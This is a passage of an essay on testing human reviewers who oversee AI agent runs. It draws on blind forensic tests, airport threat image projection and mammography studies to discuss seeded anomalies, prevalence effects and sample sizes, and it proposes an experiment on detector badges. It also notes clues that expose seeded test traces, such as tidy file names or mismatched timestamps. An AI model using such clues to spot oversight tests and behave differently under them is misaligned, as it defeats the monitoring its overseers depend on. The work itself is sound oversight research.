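Forensic laboratories have experience of hiding tests. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center adds fabricated cases to its analysts' work. Analysts completed 901 of these cases between 2015 and 2018 and recognised 51 as tests. They noticed small details: the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, several kits had consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it.

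A seeded agent trace could have similar clues, such as unusually tidy file names, timestamps that don't match the server's records or a customer who doesn't exist. The Houston laboratory has staff outside the analysts' sections prepare most of the tests. It also gives analysts a gift card for spotting a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. This scheme helps the laboratory improve the tests, but Hundl and colleagues say it made analysts hyperaware of the programme. An organisation that wants reviewers to behave normally might prefer to ask them afterwards which cases they suspected.

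All 901 cases met the laboratory's standard for satisfactory work, but that standard was sometimes narrow. In one case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that requested fingerprint processing. The analysts were also mostly running requested tests rather than searching for rare faults, so their success is weak evidence of how well people notice rare anomalies.

Reviewers also need to know in general that unannounced tests may occur, and a test must not set off a real emergency response. The mammography study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe met both requirements. The radiologists had agreed to take part, and the system revealed that a case was a test only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. An AI review queue could do the same by revealing the test when a reviewer tries to stop the run.

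### Threat image projection at airports

Airport security has the best-established system of seeded cases. Threat image projection (TIP) adds recorded X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to images of passengers' bags. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners see a message when they find a projected threat, miss one, or report a threat when TIP has not projected one. Under European Union rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

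TIP is both a measurement and a remedy, because it makes targets more common and gives screeners feedback. The hit rate therefore describes screeners who regularly see fake threats, and can't show how well they would detect threats without TIP.

The projected threats don't always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from a European airport where the hit rate was 88 per cent. They judged that 34 per cent of the images had a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray, but 8 per cent of those with a bag or suitcase.

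If screeners found the threats because of these flaws, the measured hit rate would be too high. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested this by having 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats at an odd angle to the surrounding items were easier to find, but only about one image in six had this flaw. Without it, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7 to an estimated 12.8 per cent.

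Easy backgrounds raised the hit rate much more. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out images with simple, uncluttered contents, the rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag, so TIP is likely to overestimate how many real threats screeners would find. An organisation that plants password leaks only in short, tidy traces is likely to overestimate how many real leaks its reviewers would find, for the same reason.

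Tests can also fail because people find out about them. The US congressional audit office, GAO (2016), describes covert tests in which role players carried forbidden items through airport checkpoints. When an outside contractor repeated the tests at 40 airports, screeners at most of them did worse than they had in tests by local staff. Officials said the results appeared to confirm their concern that the local tests had not stayed secret. This is a good reason to have outsiders run at least some of the seeded tests of an AI queue.

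### How many seeded cases a test needs

Ten seeds are far too few for a reliable result. If reviewers catch 8 of 10, the estimated hit rate is 80 per cent, but the uncertainty is large. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. For 8 of 10 it runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. If a second design leads reviewers to catch 6 of 10, its interval runs from 31 to 83 per cent, so the test can't show which design is better.

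Suppose reviewers really catch 60 per cent of anomalies with one badge and 75 per cent with another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided 5 per cent test, the number of anomalies needed for each badge is

n = (1.96√[2p̄(1 − p̄)] + 0.84√[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)])² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates and p̄ is their average. This gives about 152 anomalies per badge. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, reviewers would have to read about 15,200 cases with each badge to see that many. At five minutes per case, that is nearly 1,270 hours. To tell 70 from 75 per cent, they would need about 1,250 anomalies per badge.

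The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not if one reviewer sees several. A careful reviewer tends to catch most of them and a careless one tends to miss most of them. If each reviewer sees m anomalies and the correlation between one reviewer's results is ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 19 anomalies per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample grows by a factor of 2.8, from 152 anomalies per badge to about 426. With four per reviewer, it grows to only about 198. Adding reviewers therefore helps more than giving the same reviewers more cases. Having each reviewer use both badges would also help, because it removes differences in skill from the comparison, though habits from the first badge may carry over to the second.

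If 152 people all look for one password leak, the test measures how easy that leak is to find, not how well people find leaks in general. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* allowed for similar dependence among errors in the same paper by resampling whole papers, not individual errors, when it calculated its confidence intervals.

Chance also limits how fairly an organisation can judge individuals on a small number of trials. Suppose an airport requires a hit rate of at least 80 per cent and assesses each screener on 20 projected threats. A screener whose true hit rate is 88 per cent would fail about one time in twelve.

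### Why a shortcut changes the result

Making anomalies more common would save time. If half of the cases contained one, 304 cases would supply 152 anomalies. But people who see anomalies frequently also expect them and search differently. In Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people who watched simulated security cameras missed about 45 per cent of threats when there were two in two hours, and 25 per cent when threats were more frequent.

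High prevalence in a test can also change which alert design looks best. The strong warning that Kunar and Watson tested reduced misses only when cancers were common, so a test at 50 per cent prevalence would have made it look effective, even though it may not help when anomalies are rare.

A large organisation can avoid the shortcut by spreading its seeds over many reviewers. Suppose 100 reviewers each handle 100 runs a day, and one run in a thousand contains a real anomaly. Adding ten seeds a day across the whole group would raise the prevalence only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. After about 31 working days, the organisation would have the 304 seeds it needs to compare two badges. Each reviewer would have seen only about three, so correlation between one reviewer's results would matter little, but the organisation couldn't tell from the test who needs more training.

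### Laboratory and field results

Radiology allows the closest comparisons between experiments and ordinary work, because the same doctors can read the same images in both. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) had radiologists read 100 test cases in the clinic, 50 of them cancers, and none reported recognising a test case. The radiologists missed 15 of the cancers there. All six who took part in a later laboratory session found the same seven of those 15, and at least one found each of the other eight.

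The higher miss rate in the clinic agrees with laboratory research on rare targets. But the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how rare cancers were, since the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Based on the published rates, d′, which measures how well the radiologists distinguished cancers from normal cases, was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. Rarity may therefore have changed more than their criterion for reporting a cancer, although with 50 cancers the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance.

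Other comparisons of performance in tests and in the clinic have had mixed results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists did worse when they reread mammograms in a test than when they had first read them in the clinic. In *Screening Mammography*, Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) found that ten experts tended to do better when rereading their own cases in a test, though the difference in the share of cancers they found was not statistically reliable. The researchers had deliberately included many cancers that the experts had missed in the clinic. Some of those misses were probably chance errors that the experts would not repeat, which could explain part of the improvement.

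Soh and colleagues suggest that readers in earlier studies did better in the clinic because they had additional images or computer-aided detection there. When they gave readers the patients' previous mammograms in both settings, agreement between test and clinic was 0.72 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.77 they found when other experts read one test set twice. This is reasonable evidence that a test can reflect how a group of readers performs in the clinic if they have the information they normally use.

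The location of a test seems less important. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 readings of test mammograms at workshops with 237 at radiologists' own workplaces and found no reliable overall difference. The radiologists chose where to take the test, so the groups may not have been equally skilled. Both groups also knew they were being tested, which may matter more than where they took it.

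Field data also suggest that detection changes during a session. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of threat image projection results at airport checkpoints. When workload was high, the hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift continued. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, analysed 2.9 million readings of mammograms in Norway. Both true and false positives became less common later in a batch, which is consistent with radiologists becoming more reluctant to report a cancer.

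These comparisons suggest that the direction of an effect transfers better than its size. The participants were people who search images professionally, which is quite different from reviewing AI agents.

### What transfers to AI oversight

Whether participants are students or professionals matters least for the effect of rarity, which appears in both groups, and more for complex faults. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed over three times the share of silent defects that beginners did, so results from students may greatly underestimate what skilled reviewers can diagnose.

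A badge in a list is still a visual target, so findings about contrast, motion and distance from the centre of gaze probably apply to it. These findings are much less informative about whether a reviewer will understand a long trace.

When reviewers need a long time to read each trace, small differences in how quickly they look at a badge hardly matter, but they could be more tempted to stop early because each trace takes more effort. Most experiments on early stopping used displays that people could search in seconds, so they can't show the size of any such increase.

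Many experiments tested one kind of alert at a time, but a person reviewing an AI system may have alerts from several detectors, messages from colleagues and other work on the same screen. People who always notice a badge in a simple experiment may therefore miss it in practice. The health monitoring group that gave up on its automatic alerts shows that the problem is real, but not how many alerts it takes to cause it.

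Novel anomalies are the hardest to study. Participants usually know what a weapon or a cancerous mass looks like. Researchers could show reviewers an unfamiliar kind of anomaly, but only once per person, because it is no longer new once they have found it. Even this would not test anomalies that nobody anticipated, since the researchers must know about the anomaly in advance.

Results from short sessions are least reliable for habits that take months to form. Reviewers may notice a pulsing badge during the first hour but stop noticing it by the third month. Even the field experiment on changing security warnings lasted only three weeks. Reviewers also learn how reliable a detector is over many shifts, so their trust could still be changing when an ordinary experiment ends.

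### An experiment for AI oversight

None of the experiments described so far varied salience, placement, prevalence and complexity together. An experiment could do so with two versions of each.

| Factor | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Small grey badge | Large amber badge that pulses briefly |
| Placement | On the run's row and beside the step | In a separate alert panel |
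| Prevalence | 1 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Complexity | One step is wrong by itself | Two steps are wrong only in combination |

The researchers would randomly assign each reviewer to just one of eight combinations of prevalence, badge and placement, because habits from one version could affect behaviour with another. Every reviewer would see both simple and complex anomalies. Two more groups without a detector, one at each prevalence, would show whether the badges cause people to miss unflagged anomalies.

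The simulated detector should flag 80 per cent of anomalies in every group that uses it, and half of its flags should be true. Otherwise, a larger share of flags would be false when anomalies had 1 per cent prevalence, and the researchers couldn't tell whether reviewers were responding to the rarity of anomalies or to their own distrust of the flags. Reviewers should also have other work to do, as they would in practice.

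The experiment would need about 304 flagged anomalies to detect a rise in the hit rate from 60 to 75 per cent with the brighter badge, averaged over the other factors. It would need about four times as many, roughly 1,216, to detect a benefit 15 points larger for simple anomalies than for complex ones. If half of these were at 1 per cent prevalence, reviewers in that condition would have to read about 76,000 traces, because only eight in every thousand would contain an anomaly that the detector flags. At three minutes per trace, this would take 100 people about 38 hours each, without allowing for correlated results.

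That takes a lot of reviewer time, but a company with a large review team could manage it, and spreading the hours over several weeks would also show whether reviewers respond less to the badge over time. The researchers should record noticing, diagnosis, action, delay and false alarms for every run. If the brighter badge led people to notice more anomalies of both kinds but diagnose more of only the simple ones, the explanation would be the next thing to improve. If it helped at 10 per cent prevalence but not at 1 per cent, tests with frequent anomalies would be a poor way to choose badges for a real queue.
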